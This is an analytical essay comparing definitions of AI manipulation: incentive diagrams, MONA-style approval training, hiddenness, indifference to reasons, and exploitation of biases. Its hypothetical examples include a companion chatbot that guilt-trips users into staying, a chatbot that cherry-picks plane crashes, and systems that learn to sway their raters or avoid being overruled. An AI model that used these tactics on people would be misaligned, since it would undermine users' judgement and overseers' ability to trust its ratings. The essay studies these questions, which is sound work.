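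To stop this, the designers could make the AI predict purchases from the player's original ranking of the swords. But the match also teaches her about the game, and this change doesn't protect that knowledge from the AI's influence. If what she learns is correlated with how she ranks the swords, the AI can earn its reward by influencing what she learns instead. It may then choose the same opponents as an AI that was trying to change her ranking.

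The designers could also protect her knowledge, and then anything else that correlates with it. A commenter on the post points out that each addition makes the AI worse at its job, and that choosing opponents at random would achieve the same thing more simply.

In reply to the post, the researchers who made the proposal agreed that a system may influence something it has no incentive to control. They had already changed their term from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. The 2025 version of Carey and colleagues' paper adds a separate concept, the impact incentive, which also covers predictable side effects. It would apply to the radicalizing feed, but also to the weather assistant, since people predictably believe accurate forecasts.

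### Which states to protect

This method works best on the video feed that narrows a viewer's tastes. If the designers classify her preferences as delicate, the feed earns no reward from making her easier to predict. How well the method handles the other five test cases depends on what else the designers protect.

A maths tutor might be rewarded according to a pupil's score on a ten-question test. The pupil would answer four questions correctly without a lesson on fractions and eight with one. If her knowledge is treated as delicate, the reward is calculated from the knowledge she would have had anyway, so her predicted score is four whether the tutor gives a good lesson, a bad lesson or none. The tutor might still teach her something as a side effect, but nothing in its training favours doing so. If her knowledge is not treated as delicate, the tutor gets full credit for teaching, but the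 method no longer protects her from being taught something false that happens to raise her score.

Later work suggests a way to reward the tutor without measuring changes in the pupil. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train a system to maximize only its reward for the current step, which includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later. They prove that such a system has an instrumental control incentive on the current state, reward and approval, but not on any later state or reward. An experienced teacher could approve a lesson on fractions because she expects it to help, and the tutor would learn to give such lessons even though it earned no reward for the pupil's later progress.

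The system still has an incentive to sway whoever gives the approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge this, and give the example of making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. A separate teacher may be hard to fool about fractions, but the natural source of approval for a companion chatbot is the user, so the chatbot would learn to sway her.

If a user's feelings are treated as delicate, the companion chatbot gets no credit for making her feel too guilty to leave, but it also gets no credit for cheering her up. Software that selects smoking warnings would get no credit for frightening smokers into quitting. If beliefs about danger are delicate, neither the chatbot that lists plane crashes nor a weather assistant that earns good ratings by keeping its users dry would get credit for influence through those beliefs. In each case, the manipulation and the ordinary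 influence take the same route through the diagram, so no choice of delicate states can separate them. Clark (2026) likewise argues in *The Veto Variable* that an AI's incentive to avoid being overruled does not determine whether it complies, makes itself indispensable or influences people.

Designers could draw the diagram in finer detail, with one variable for beliefs based on good evidence and another for beliefs based on a misleading selection of evidence. But they would first have to decide what distinguishes the two, as they would to tell Bob's case from Diana's.

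Even a coarse diagram is hard to draw. Carroll and colleagues point out that a person's preferences, her beliefs and the AI system itself may not have clean boundaries, and that the AI may represent the world without any such divisions. Kanwal and Tran use separate variables for preferences and beliefs, but say that each often depends on the other and that nobody can observe either directly. They also divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants to lasting values. If a designer protected only the values, a feed could still earn reward by creating cravings.

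Farquhar and colleagues describe choosing which states are delicate as a complicated ethical decision. Their definition gives some guidance, since a delicate state must be open to harmful manipulation. But designers then need some idea of what harmful manipulation is before they can use the method to prevent it.

### Why blocking a route still requires a baseline

Cutting an arrow does not avoid the arguments about baselines, even though it concerns how a system earns its reward rather than how much a person has changed. The reward still depends on the delicate state, which here is the user's tastes. A feed cannot predict a click without assuming something about what the user likes, so if the calculation ignores the feed's effect on her tastes, it must use some other tastes instead.

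Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to supply the replacement values for the user's tastes. Designers can predict how those tastes would develop under a policy they trust, apply a rule for how tastes usually develop, or hold them at their present value. Farquhar and colleagues consider the trusted policy the most principled choice, provided that designers can simulate its effects well. The replacement values must not depend on the system's action, or the system would again have an incentive to change the user's tastes. If designers used the tastes that the system's own behaviour produces, the formula would reduce to ordinary reinforcement learning.

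The river example shows how much the default policy matters. If the designers had chosen a default that barges, the calculation would assume that the person will be in the river at the next step whatever the agent does. Barging first and trying the blocked short path twice in a row would then both score 10. Both beat the long path, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the harmless option.

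That default is clearly wrong for a person on a riverbank, but a similar mistake is easier to make with tastes or political views. A random feed may be polarizing, as in the discussion of natural preference shifts. If so, a recommender scored with that feed as the default would choose articles for the more polarized reader the feed would be expected to produce. The recommender would have no incentive to polarize the actual reader, but those articles might do so as a side effect.

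The AI maths tutor would still earn nothing for teaching the pupil even if the baseline were a human tutor. That baseline allowed for teaching under Kanwal and Tran's budget, but here it would only mean assuming that the pupil already learns as much as a human could teach her.

Also, when effects take more than one step, no experiment can isolate the part of the reward that the objective counts. A recommendation changes what a reader clicks on today, and those clicks can affect both her later tastes and the site's later reward. To separate the two effects, the same clicks would have to happen, so that they affect the reward, and also not happen, so that they don't affect her tastes. Farquhar and colleagues note that a simulation can separate the effects because its designers control every variable, but that real applications would need further assumptions or approximations.

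*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), a paper on language models that simulate users, found a partial way around this. It assigns the model a persona and checks whether this changes answers that the persona should not affect. To identify those answers, it first labels which traits have an admissible route to which topics. It does not try to measure the effect along each route, because the intermediate steps are hidden inside the model. But if a trait is labeled as having no admissible route to a topic, any effect must have come by a forbidden one, so measuring the total effect is enough.

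The same shortcut could work for some real systems. A weather assistant should not change its users' views on immigration, so if a randomized trial showed that it did, nobody would need to trace how. The shortcut does not help with a news feed, which can change those views by informing people or by misleading them.

This kind of method also leaves the company's own incentives in place. Carroll and colleagues distinguish removing an incentive, for example by making a system unable to affect people, from hiding it, and they classify this kind of method as hiding it. The system optimizes as if its outputs could not change the user, but they still can, and the company still earns more when they do.

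### Legitimate ways to change someone's values

*The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays by Nora Ammann, focuses on how people's values change, rather than on which parts of a person to protect. Ammann argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. In her view, whether a change is legitimate depends on how it came about, not on whether the new values are good.

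In one of Ammann's examples, a man who finds jazz boring suspects that he is missing something. He spends weeks listening to it and going to concerts, and gradually comes to love it. A woman also comes to love jazz, after joining a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. The result is the same, but most people would object only to the second case. Ammann thinks the main difference is how much each person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

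This criterion separates some cases that look the same in a diagram of preferences and rewards. A smoking warning leaves the smoker free to look away and think it over. The companion's appeals to guilt begin when the user tries to leave, so they interfere with her ability to stop. The criterion is harder to apply to a person who becomes obsessed with jazz after weeks of recommended videos. Ammann places that case somewhere between the other two, because nobody forced the person to watch, but the person did not set out to change, and the platform may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

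Education is also a hard case. Few pupils choose to study fractions, and most cannot stop the lesson, so a strict version of the criterion would count a lot of good teaching as illegitimate. Ammann presents her account as provisional and names parenting and education as cases for testing it. The word "legitimate" implies approval, so the criterion is descriptive only if someone can say how much control a person needs without appealing to what is acceptable.

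The other half of Ammann's claim, about preventing legitimate change, points to a drawback of path-specific objectives. A recommender that gets no reward through its effect on users' tastes has no incentive to keep those tastes fixed, which is an improvement on a system that benefits from predictable users. But it also gets no reward for helping the man discover jazz, even if he asks it to. It could still keep recommending the same few songs for years because they suit his existing tastes.

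To judge how a user's preferences changed, we need evidence about the user as well as the system. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers what an AI should learn from people whose moral judgements change over time. If someone has thought further about a question, the AI should probably give more weight to her latest answers. If her answers vary at random, it should use a method that tolerates noise. The paper concludes that choosing between these methods requires knowing what caused the change.

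*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, gives its graders written rules for a similar judgement. The graders look for people who have inappropriately taken on an AI's values. They do not count someone who changes her mind after reflecting on the AI's perspective and integrating it thoughtfully, and who feels that the new view is authentically her own. They also do not count people whom the AI has helped to express values they already held.

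These rules are more useful to a grader than an arrow in a diagram, because a transcript can contain signs of reflection. But they rely heavily on how the change seems to the person who changed. Someone who gives up flying after a chatbot lists real plane crashes might think it over carefully and believe her new caution is her own, without learning what the chatbot left out.

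## Hidden influence and indifference to the user's reasons

Two views of manipulation don't need a baseline. Some philosophers think manipulation is always hidden from its target, as the chatbot's aim was hidden from the user who gave up flying. She would probably feel tricked if she found out what it was trying to do. Other philosophers think manipulation can happen in plain view, and that it depends on whether the influencer is indifferent to the target's reasons.

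### Influence the target cannot see

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. In their view, manipulating someone means intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily detect it if she tried to work out what was affecting her.

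Persuasion and coercion are more open than manipulation, since people usually know when someone is arguing with them or threatening them. Lying is one kind of manipulation, as when someone gets a partner to clean the house by falsely saying that a mother is coming to visit. But people can also manipulate with true statements. A psychiatrist's truthful advertisement would be manipulative if it went only to people who seemed depressed, at the times of day when they felt worst. Susser and colleagues don't object to nutrition labels, which help shoppers think, but they consider it plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified, for a cafeteria to put healthy food at eye level.

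This definition does not require harm. Susser and colleagues believe that manipulation always damages autonomy, even when it benefits the person, but they treat this damage as a result of manipulation, not as part of its definition. Klenk and Hancock (2019), however, argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, so anyone who says a technology reduces autonomy needs to test whether it does.

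### Four things a system can hide

Zard notes in *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) that some manipulators hide the stimulus, while others show it but hide their role or intentions. With an AI system, four things may be hidden from the user: that the system is influencing her, the purpose of the influence, how the influence works on her, and how the system was trained. The table applies these to the six test cases, using rough guesses about what a typical user knows.

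| | The influence itself | Its aim | Its method | The system's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather assistant | Known | Known | Known | Hidden |
| Maths tutor | Known | Known | Partly hidden | Hidden |
| Smoking warning | Known | Known | Known | None |
| Narrowing video feed | Known | Known | Hidden | Hidden |
| Guilt-tripping companion | Known | Known | Known | Hidden |
| Plane-crash chatbot | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

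If hiding any one of these is enough, all five AI systems are covert. Few people know how a weather model was trained, and even a recommender's engineers may not know why it chose one video over another. Susser and colleagues come close to this loose reading when they argue that digital technology is already hidden in a sense, because people stop noticing a familiar app and attend only to what it shows them. They conclude that its influence is often hidden and "potentially manipulative". The same argument applies to a weather app, which people also stop noticing once it is familiar.

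On a very strict reading, the influence itself must be hidden, and only the plane-crash chatbot qualifies. Susser and colleagues mostly use a standard between these two, on which influence is hidden if the target isn't conscious of the manipulator's strategy at the time. The "method" column corresponds to this standard. It sorts the cases better than any other column, because it includes the video feed and the plane-crash chatbot and excludes the weather assistant. But it misses the companion, and it may include the tutor, because pupils seldom know why they got one exercise and not another.

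The rest of the definition might exempt the tutor, since good teaching doesn't exploit a weakness. But Klenk (2023) points out in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* that the same three authors, in a longer article, call hiddenness the only necessary condition and treat exploiting weaknesses as just the means of keeping influence hidden. The tutor's makers could also say they never intended to hide anything, but so could the video company, because its feed may have learned to narrow people's tastes without anyone planning it.

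Zard tries to close this gap by combining hidden influence with an idea of Klenk's. On Zard's definition, it is enough that the manipulator *disregarded* the fact that some aspect of the influence stayed hidden. This would cover a company that trains a feed to maximize watch time and doesn't care whether viewers notice how it works. But "some aspect" is again very loose. A weather company that wanted people to carry umbrellas, and didn't care whether they understood forecasting, would also count as a manipulator if they took its advice. Zard adds that practices can be more or less manipulative, depending on how likely they are to exploit a weakness in the target's decision-making. The forecast would then score close to zero because it exploits no weakness, even though just as much of its influence stays hidden.

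### Guilt in plain view

When a companion app replies to a goodbye with "You're leaving already?", very little of the influence is hidden. The user can see that the reply is meant to keep her talking by making her feel bad.

Susser and colleagues suspect that an open guilt trip is usually one the manipulator tried to hide but the target saw through. We might call the manipulator manipulative for trying, but strictly speaking they haven't manipulated anyone. Once the target knows about the influence, she can take it into account like anything else that bears on her decision.

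That may be true of many guilt trips between people, but it doesn't fit the app, which made no attempt at concealment. Recognizing a guilt trip also doesn't always stop the guilt. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk collects several cases in which knowing about the influence doesn't protect the target. In one, which he takes from Moti Gorin, a recovering alcoholic is competing with a colleague for a promotion. The colleague drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he doesn't hide his intentions. She relapses and loses the promotion. In one of Klenk's own examples, a marketing expert called Zaire starts seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is getting them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her plan not to have children.

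The companion's user can close the app whenever she likes, so it hasn't coerced her, and it hasn't persuaded her either, because it hasn't given her a good reason to stay. Her case conflicts with the argument by Carroll and colleagues that influence the target can see is always either persuasion or coercion. If they are right, open manipulation isn't a separate category, which is a good reason to resist these examples and one that Klenk takes seriously.

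Klenk also argues that if manipulation has to be hidden, an attempt stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. Suppose a car salesman tells a buyer to imagine what his colleagues will think when they see him in an expensive model. Whether this is manipulation would depend on how alert the buyer is, or even on luck, though the salesman does the same thing either way. Klenk worries that requiring manipulation to be hidden makes victims partly responsible for their own manipulation. It would also encourage governments to educate the public instead of regulating companies.

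This argument is weaker than the examples. Deception also depends on the victim, because a lie that nobody believes deceives nobody, yet we still blame the liar. Susser and colleagues can likewise blame a manipulator whose attempt fails, and they describe attempted covertness as central to their account. But this reply doesn't help with the companion, which doesn't try to hide anything.

### What disclosure changes

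If manipulation is hidden influence, then influence that has been disclosed should no longer count as manipulation, but Susser and colleagues don't think a simple notice is enough. To neutralize the influence, the target would have to understand who is manipulating her, what strategies they are using and why. Ordinary privacy notices are unlikely to give her that understanding, since short ones leave out too much and thorough ones overwhelm the reader.

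If two chatbots met this standard, the one that lists plane crashes would add that its operator wants to stop people flying and that it has left out every flight that landed safely. This would probably remove much of the effect, which depended on the user treating the crashes as a fair picture of the risk. She could look up how many flights land safely and decide for herself. The chatbot would be openly campaigning against flying, though its stories might still frighten her.

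The companion app now warns users that it will try to make them feel guilty for leaving, because the company earns more when they stay. The warning gives a user a reason to distrust the app, but no reason to stay. If she feels guilty anyway and stays another ten minutes, it would be odd to say the app has persuaded her. Klenk quotes the philosopher Allen Wood, who finds manipulation without deception "more appalling than reassuring". Disclosure works well against influence that relies on a false impression, but less well against pressure.

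Disclosure can also be manipulative. In his 2023 paper, Klenk considers a company that explains its algorithm in a video. In his view, if the company chose a video because it thought this would win users' favour, rather than because videos help people understand, the choice is manipulative even if everything in the video is true. He also cites evidence that telling people an advertisement is personalized does not significantly change their decisions.

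### Choosing whatever works

Klenk's own account drops hiddenness altogether. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he says that someone acts manipulatively if and only if two things are true:

- They aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method.
- They disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The second condition concerns the method, not the goal. A father who knows that his daughter has good reasons to eat vegetables, but uses whatever gets her to eat them, is acting manipulatively in Klenk's sense, though perhaps not wrongly. Another of Gorin's examples is a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks arguments are the best way to win. Klenk counts her as a manipulator too, since she cares only about what works. In Robert Noggle's influential account, manipulation depends on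 whether the influence is meant to make the target's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal, whereas Klenk considers whether the influencer's own motives fall short of one.

Klenk first called this "careless" influence, but the word suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many of them plan in detail. He now calls it indifference. A swindler may choose every word carefully and be indifferent only to whether those words show the victim any reasons.

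Aims and disregard seem to require a mind, which is a problem for a theory about software. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) therefore defines manipulation as influence that has a particular goal and whose choice of means isn't explained by the aim of revealing reasons. The goal can be a function rather than someone's intention. For example, some websites make subscriptions hard to cancel. The function of this design is to keep people subscribed, which explains why the page looks as it does, even if no individual intended the result. An earlier post in the same series, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), applies this to YouTube's recommender, whose function is to keep people engaged. Its influence is not accidental, even if nobody intended its effect on a particular viewer.

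On this account, a system can be manipulative without intending to manipulate, deceive or harm. A companion app's guilt trip is manipulative if the app uses it because it keeps people talking, whether or not they recognize the tactic. The plane-crash chatbot is manipulative because it chose its facts for their effect on the user's plans, and would have chosen others if those had worked better.

The companion might technically not count as manipulative if its language model merely picked up guilt trips from human writing. Keeping people in the app would then become the function of the guilt trips only once the company noticed that they increased usage and kept them for that reason.

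### A feed, a forecast and a tutor

A feed trained only on clicks clearly meets Klenk's definition. Its function is to get people to click, and revealing reasons to them plays no part in its training. Klenk says the same of YouTube's "watch next" recommendations, since the system never checks whether an extremist video gives the viewer any reason to watch it.

But suppose a man has a leaking tap, and the feed shows him a clear repair video, which he uses to fix it. On the narrow reading Klenk adopts in his 2023 paper, only the influencer's motives matter. An honest attempt to reveal reasons is not manipulation even if it fails, while influence with some other aim is manipulation even if it happens to reveal reasons. The repair video therefore counts as manipulative.

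The video's usefulness was arguably no accident. The man clicked because he needed help, and the feed had learned from the clicks of other people who needed help, so revealing reasons could be part of why it showed him the video. But Klenk suggests in a footnote that revealing reasons must be a robust motive, even if it isn't the only or main one. This means the influencer would choose the same means across a range of circumstances. The feed wouldn't, because it would show the man a funny video about a plumber instead if that got more clicks.

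The same test works well for the weather assistant. If its training rewards accuracy, it will forecast rain whenever the data support it, whether or not users like it. Rain is a reason to take an umbrella, and forecasts are meant to give people such reasons. Arguably, the assistant isn't trying to get anyone to do anything, so the definition doesn't apply. An assistant trained on users' ratings might give the same forecast in the same words. But if people rated cheerful forecasts higher before a holiday weekend, it would start predicting sunshine, so it counts as manipulative.

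These two assistants also got different results on the graphical test for incentives, but the difference here seems less arbitrary because it predicts what each will do when the truth is unpopular.

Teaching can also pass under Klenk's account, though not under the graphical test. An AI maths tutor passes if it chooses exercises because they help pupils see why an answer is right, but fails if it is trained only on test scores and would teach tricks instead whenever they raised scores more. Similarly, officials who chose a picture for the smoking warning because it vividly shows a real danger would pass, but not officials who would have been just as happy with a picture of a disease that smoking doesn't cause.

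### An error or a discovery

Most people would find it strange to say that the repair video manipulated anyone. If the account implies this, it seems too broad. Klenk accepts that his account covers many economic transactions, since sellers often don't aim to show buyers their reasons. He replies that his definition is descriptive, so calling something manipulative doesn't imply that it's wrong. He suspects that such influence is often acceptable, as between parents and young children.

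This reply is consistent, but it makes the label less useful. According to *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, if we showed that YouTube's recommender is manipulative, we would immediately learn something about its ethical status. We would learn little if the label also applied to every useful video that a click-trained feed recommends.

The result looks more like a discovery if it concerns the whole feed rather than the single video. Training on clicks keeps a feed useful only as long as people click on what is useful to them. That is a defect even before the feed has harmed or misled anyone. Klenk also distinguishes acting manipulatively from being manipulated, and his definition covers only the first. He can therefore say that the feed acts manipulatively without saying that it manipulated the man with the leaking tap.

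But an auditor also needs to know which recommendations to worry about, and Klenk's account gives the same label to a feed that has narrowed a million people's tastes and one that has so far only helped people with plumbing. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk himself names the risk of an overly broad classification of generative AI as a key challenge for his account.

### Finding the explanation

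Both accounts depend on facts about the influencer that can be hard to establish. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) illustrates why such facts seem necessary. Alice scrolls through photos of her friends at parties, becomes dissatisfied with her quiet evenings, sees an advertisement for concert tickets and buys two. The site's algorithm had learned that people like her click on such advertisements after seeing photos like these. In another version, there is no advertisement, but her friend Brandon happens to invite her to the concert at the same moment. Her state of mind is no better than in the first version, but Brandon hasn't manipulated her, because he didn't know how she felt.

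The obvious difference is intention, but Graff doubts that we can find a suitable intention behind the advertisement. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions of its own, and its public statements are too carefully managed to be good evidence of them. Individual employees can plausibly deny that they intended or even foresaw the result. Attributing intentions to the algorithm is even more controversial.

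Graff then considers Pepp and colleagues' condition, which does not require intention. A feature of a system can be manipulative only if the system has that feature partly because the feature tends to influence people in that way. This separates the advertisement from Brandon's message, which he would have sent anyway. Graff thinks the condition is a step in the right direction, but objects that nobody can explain many outputs of complex learning systems.

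That objection also threatens Klenk's account, since he too asks what explains an influence. It seems less serious for a feed trained only on clicks, because we can know what its training rewarded without explaining why it chose a particular video. The objection is stronger for systems with mixed origins. Graff notes that real social media feeds probably combine several learned models with settings chosen by staff, advertisers' preferences and some human moderation. A chatbot may have learned from human writing, users' ratings and its developer's rules, and any of these could explain a given sentence.

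Klenk suggests asking whether the influencer would have chosen the same method even if it had not shown the user any reasons. His example is Headspace, a meditation app that sends users reminders called "Mindful Moments". If its designers would have chosen these reminders even without showing users any reasons to be mindful, the designers were after something else, such as more use of the app, and the reminders are manipulative. (Klenk's text treats "no" as the answer that indicates manipulation, which looks like a slip.) The test is sensible, but an outsider would need to know a lot about the designers to apply it. Klenk also concedes that he has no full answer to whose motives count when many people with different aims build a system.

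The transcript of a conversation may not be enough to identify manipulation either. Two chatbots could give a user the same sound argument, one because it is sound and the other because it persuades. On Klenk's account only the second is manipulative, and an auditor could tell them apart only by testing how each behaves when a bad argument would be more persuasive.

### Whether an exact line exists

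Graff would like to find necessary and sufficient conditions that separate wrongful online influence from the harmless kind, but is unsure whether anyone can, because the wrongful cases may not fit a neat definition. This doubt gets some support from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which reports little agreement on how to tell whether an influence is manipulative, even among medical ethicists who agree that manipulation invalidates consent.

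Alternatively, the word "manipulation" may cover several different things. Guilt trips and hidden persuasion might both be manipulation without sharing any feature that makes them so. *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* points out that this would be a practical problem for the law, because we could no longer assume that all forms of manipulation deserve the same basic moral response. A single ban might then treat very different practices alike.

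None of this shows that the clear cases are unclear. Susser and colleagues suggest that manipulation may be a matter of degree, with influence becoming more manipulative the less people understand it. A concept can be useful without a sharp boundary, as "tall" is. But degrees of hiddenness don't explain why the companion still seems to be a clear case of manipulation, since it is open about nearly everything.

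Graff proposes looking for risks to autonomy instead of manipulation. Graff argues that online influence is wrongful, other things being equal, if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it. Graff compares this to negligence. A landlord whose building collapses on its tenants is at fault whatever the landlord intended, and exposing people to asbestos is wrong even if nobody can prove that it caused a particular cancer. Likewise, a regulator wouldn't have to prove that a feed undermined one user's autonomy on a particular evening. Features that make such damage likely should raise concern, though the concern may turn out to be unfounded.

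This avoids most of the difficulty of explaining a system's outputs, but it no longer describes manipulation without judging it. Graff's standard is about what is wrongful, and it includes damage to autonomy, which many would count as harm. It also requires an account of autonomy, for which Graff proposes two conditions: a person must be able to act for good reasons, and her decisions must fit her broader commitments and plans. If Alice had decided to spend her free evenings learning French, a feed that kept tempting her out to concerts would threaten the second condition, even though a concert is a good way to spend an evening.

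Klenk and Graff both rely on the idea of a person's reasons, but neither fully specifies it. Klenk says that the ideal of revealing reasons needs more work. Graff deliberately leaves open whether people have reasons to do whatever they would want after thinking rationally, or whether some things are not worth doing however much a person wants them. The difference matters when a viewer has thought about it and still wants to watch prank videos until two in the morning. On the first view, she may have reason to watch the next one her feed shows her, but on the second she may not.

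## Good reasons versus exploited biases in chatbot replies

An auditor who cannot find out why a chatbot chose a reply can still examine how the reply influences people. It might give the user evidence, frighten her, or exploit a known bias, such as the tendency to rely too heavily on the first number one hears. Several definitions of manipulation depend on which of these psychological processes the influence uses.

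### Bypassed, tricked or pressed

Zachary Kenton and five colleagues at DeepMind proposed an early definition of this kind in *Alignment of Language Agents*. They count a chatbot's communication as manipulative if a person takes something in from it and then responds in a way that benefits the chatbot, for at least one of these reasons:

- The chatbot has bypassed her rational deliberation.
- She has adopted a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an unsuitable desire or emotion.
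- She is under pressure, because the chatbot will make her pay some cost if she doesn't do what it tells her.

Each reason comes from a philosophical account of manipulation that has problems on its own. An account based on faulty mental states covers tricks but leaves out charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, while one based on pressure covers emotional blackmail but leaves out many tricks. Counting an influence as manipulation if it fits any of the accounts brings in the missing cases, but also every harmless case that any one account wrongly includes.

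Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of manipulation might cover a story that plays on the emotions, or a joke that works by making people briefly believe something false. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a sad story, cries, and gives it a top rating. The chatbot has earned reward by moving her, arguably bypassing her deliberation. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the definition would exclude some of these cases if the chatbot made clear that it was only entertaining her, but they still call its breadth a notable downside.

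The benefit condition excludes accidents. Kenton and colleagues measure benefit by the system's objective, for example a higher reward, so a chatbot that frightens someone through a random error isn't manipulating her if it gains nothing. They don't require the system to have any intention. Their definition improves on looking at incentives alone because it doesn't count the maths tutor as manipulative, even though the tutor has the same kind of incentive to change its user as the narrowing video feed. The tutor gains when the pupil learns, but a well-chosen exercise works through her deliberation and leaves her with a true belief about fractions.

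But the benefit condition also excludes some cases of manipulation. A companion chatbot that guilt-trips a user only because it learned to from human writing may gain nothing when she stays, so under this definition it hasn't manipulated her.

### Biases and heuristics

El-Sayed and colleagues, who include Kenton, left out the benefit condition three years later. Their definition concerns what an output is likely to do to the user, whatever the system gains from it. An output is manipulative if it meets three clauses:

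1. It is likely to convince users to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour.
2. It does this by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making.

Heuristics are mental shortcuts, and cognitive biases are the predictable errors they produce. Rational persuasion meets only the first of the three clauses.

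El-Sayed and colleagues also list mechanisms of persuasion, and several closely match the test cases. Fearmongering includes treating isolated incidents as a trend, and cherry-picking means leaving out relevant information. The chatbot that lists real plane crashes does both. The companion stirs up guilt, and El-Sayed and colleagues cite evidence that people who expect to feel guilty are more likely to comply. Other mechanisms are less obviously sinister, such as flattery, which builds rapport. Anchoring lets a first suggestion shape what follows. For example, when someone asks for the most important political questions, the chatbot's first few topics set the agenda. Reference-point framing presents the same outcome as a gain or as a loss.

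They rate deception and strategies such as gaslighting as the riskiest mechanisms, followed by rapport, humanlike features and framing, with personalisation as the least risky. A chatbot that personalises its case for taking the train, for example, might stress speed to one user and emissions to another, and both are good reasons. The ranking is for deciding which safeguards to develop first, so finding a mechanism in a reply doesn't settle whether the reply is manipulative. Many replies also mix good reasons with manipulation. In their example, a fitness coach cites scientific evidence for exercise and also shames the client about his body.

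A definition based on biases can miss people who manipulate by changing the situation. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, retells Joel Rudinow's story of Smith, whom a psychiatric clinic refuses to admit. Smith climbs a water tower and makes a scene, and when the police bring him back, the clinic admits him. He has exploited no bias in the admitting officer, who now has a good reason to admit him. An AI agent managing someone's accounts could similarly let her free plan lapse so that paying for the expensive one became the sensible choice.

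### No reply without a heuristic

People use heuristics all the time, often to their advantage. Someone who takes an umbrella because last week's forecasts were right is using one. El-Sayed and colleagues cite Gerd Gigerenzer's view that intuition and experience can lead to better decisions than complex analysis in uncertain situations.

A chatbot cannot avoid engaging heuristics, even if its developers want it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a surgeon who has to describe an operation to a patient. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation when told that 90% survive than when told that 10% die. The surgeon can give both figures, but one has to come first. A chatbot must also choose an order, a tone and a degree of confidence, and readers respond to all of these. If engaging a heuristic is enough to meet the second clause, almost every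 convincing reply meets it.

El-Sayed and colleagues accept that any conversation has to arrange information somehow. They object to arrangements that, for example, use a bias to hide the most relevant facts or distract from them. A chatbot's reply can therefore engage a bias without exploiting it.

Exploiting a bias could mean choosing the wording because of the bias. Passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't excuse someone who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, a surgeon must give one figure first, but that doesn't entitle her to pick whichever gets her way. This account works well for surgeons, but applying it to chatbots again requires explaining why they produced an output, which is difficult. A confident tone may have survived training because confident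 answers were more often right, or because the people rating them liked it.

"Exploit" could instead mean using a shortcut where it misleads the person. It would then be fine to trust a reliable forecast but not a confident guess. But the third clause adds roughly the same condition.

### Without the third clause

The table shows how removing the third clause affects the six test cases. It uses "exploit" in the broad sense of "engage" and applies the definition to pictures and video feeds, although El-Sayed and colleagues wrote it for text from generative AI.

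| | First two clauses only | All three clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Weather assistant | Manipulation: the user trusts a source that sounds sure | Not manipulation |
| Maths tutor | Manipulation: praise and easy early exercises build confidence | Not manipulation |
| Smoking warning | Manipulation: a vivid picture makes the danger feel closer | Probably not manipulation |
| Narrowing video feed | Manipulation: habit makes the next video hard to refuse | Probably manipulation |
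| Guilt-tripping companion | Manipulation: guilt makes people comply | Manipulation |
| Plane-crash chatbot | Manipulation: selected stories distort the risk | Manipulation |

The third clause excludes all three harmless cases but still covers the other three. If "exploit" means only leading someone wrong, the second clause already excludes the forecast and the tutor, so the third adds little.

The clause is a harm condition only if harm includes damage to autonomy. Barnhill's flirting nurse, for example, could meet the clause while saving her patient from a heart attack.

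The clause is more plausible as a plain description of thinking that has gone badly when it refers to "quality" than when it refers to "autonomy", which people value and disagree about. If a user overestimates the danger of flying after talking to a chatbot, an evaluator can show that her judgement of the risk has got worse without asking whether staying at home was better for her. "Degrade" also requires a comparison. A smoker who has spent years not thinking about cancer may decide better after seeing a shocking picture than she did before, but worse than she would after calmly reading the statistics, so whether the picture degraded her decision-making depends on the baseline.

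The evaluator also needs a standard for good thinking. Beliefs about the risk of flying can be checked against accident records, but no comparable record shows how much a person should fear a cigarette or how guilty they should feel about saying goodbye.

### The influencer's own standards

Robert Noggle's 1996 account offers the best repair, because it uses the influencer's own standards and doesn't require damage to the target. Werner (2024) sets it out in detail in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. Noggle pictures beliefs, desires and emotions as levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what we believe we have reason to do, and emotions should draw our attention to whatever is most important. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from its ideal setting or stop it from getting there.

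Noggle's account has to specify whose opinion counts, because people disagree about which beliefs, desires and emotions are ideal. He doubts that there is an objective fact about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance. He also rejects the target's standards, because a speaker who didn't know them could never tell whether he was manipulating her. He therefore uses the influencer's standards. On this account, a person manipulates someone if he intentionally influences her beliefs, desires or emotions so that they end up further from what he considers ideal for her than they otherwise would. Noggle considers lying similar, since a liar tries to make someone believe what he thinks is false.

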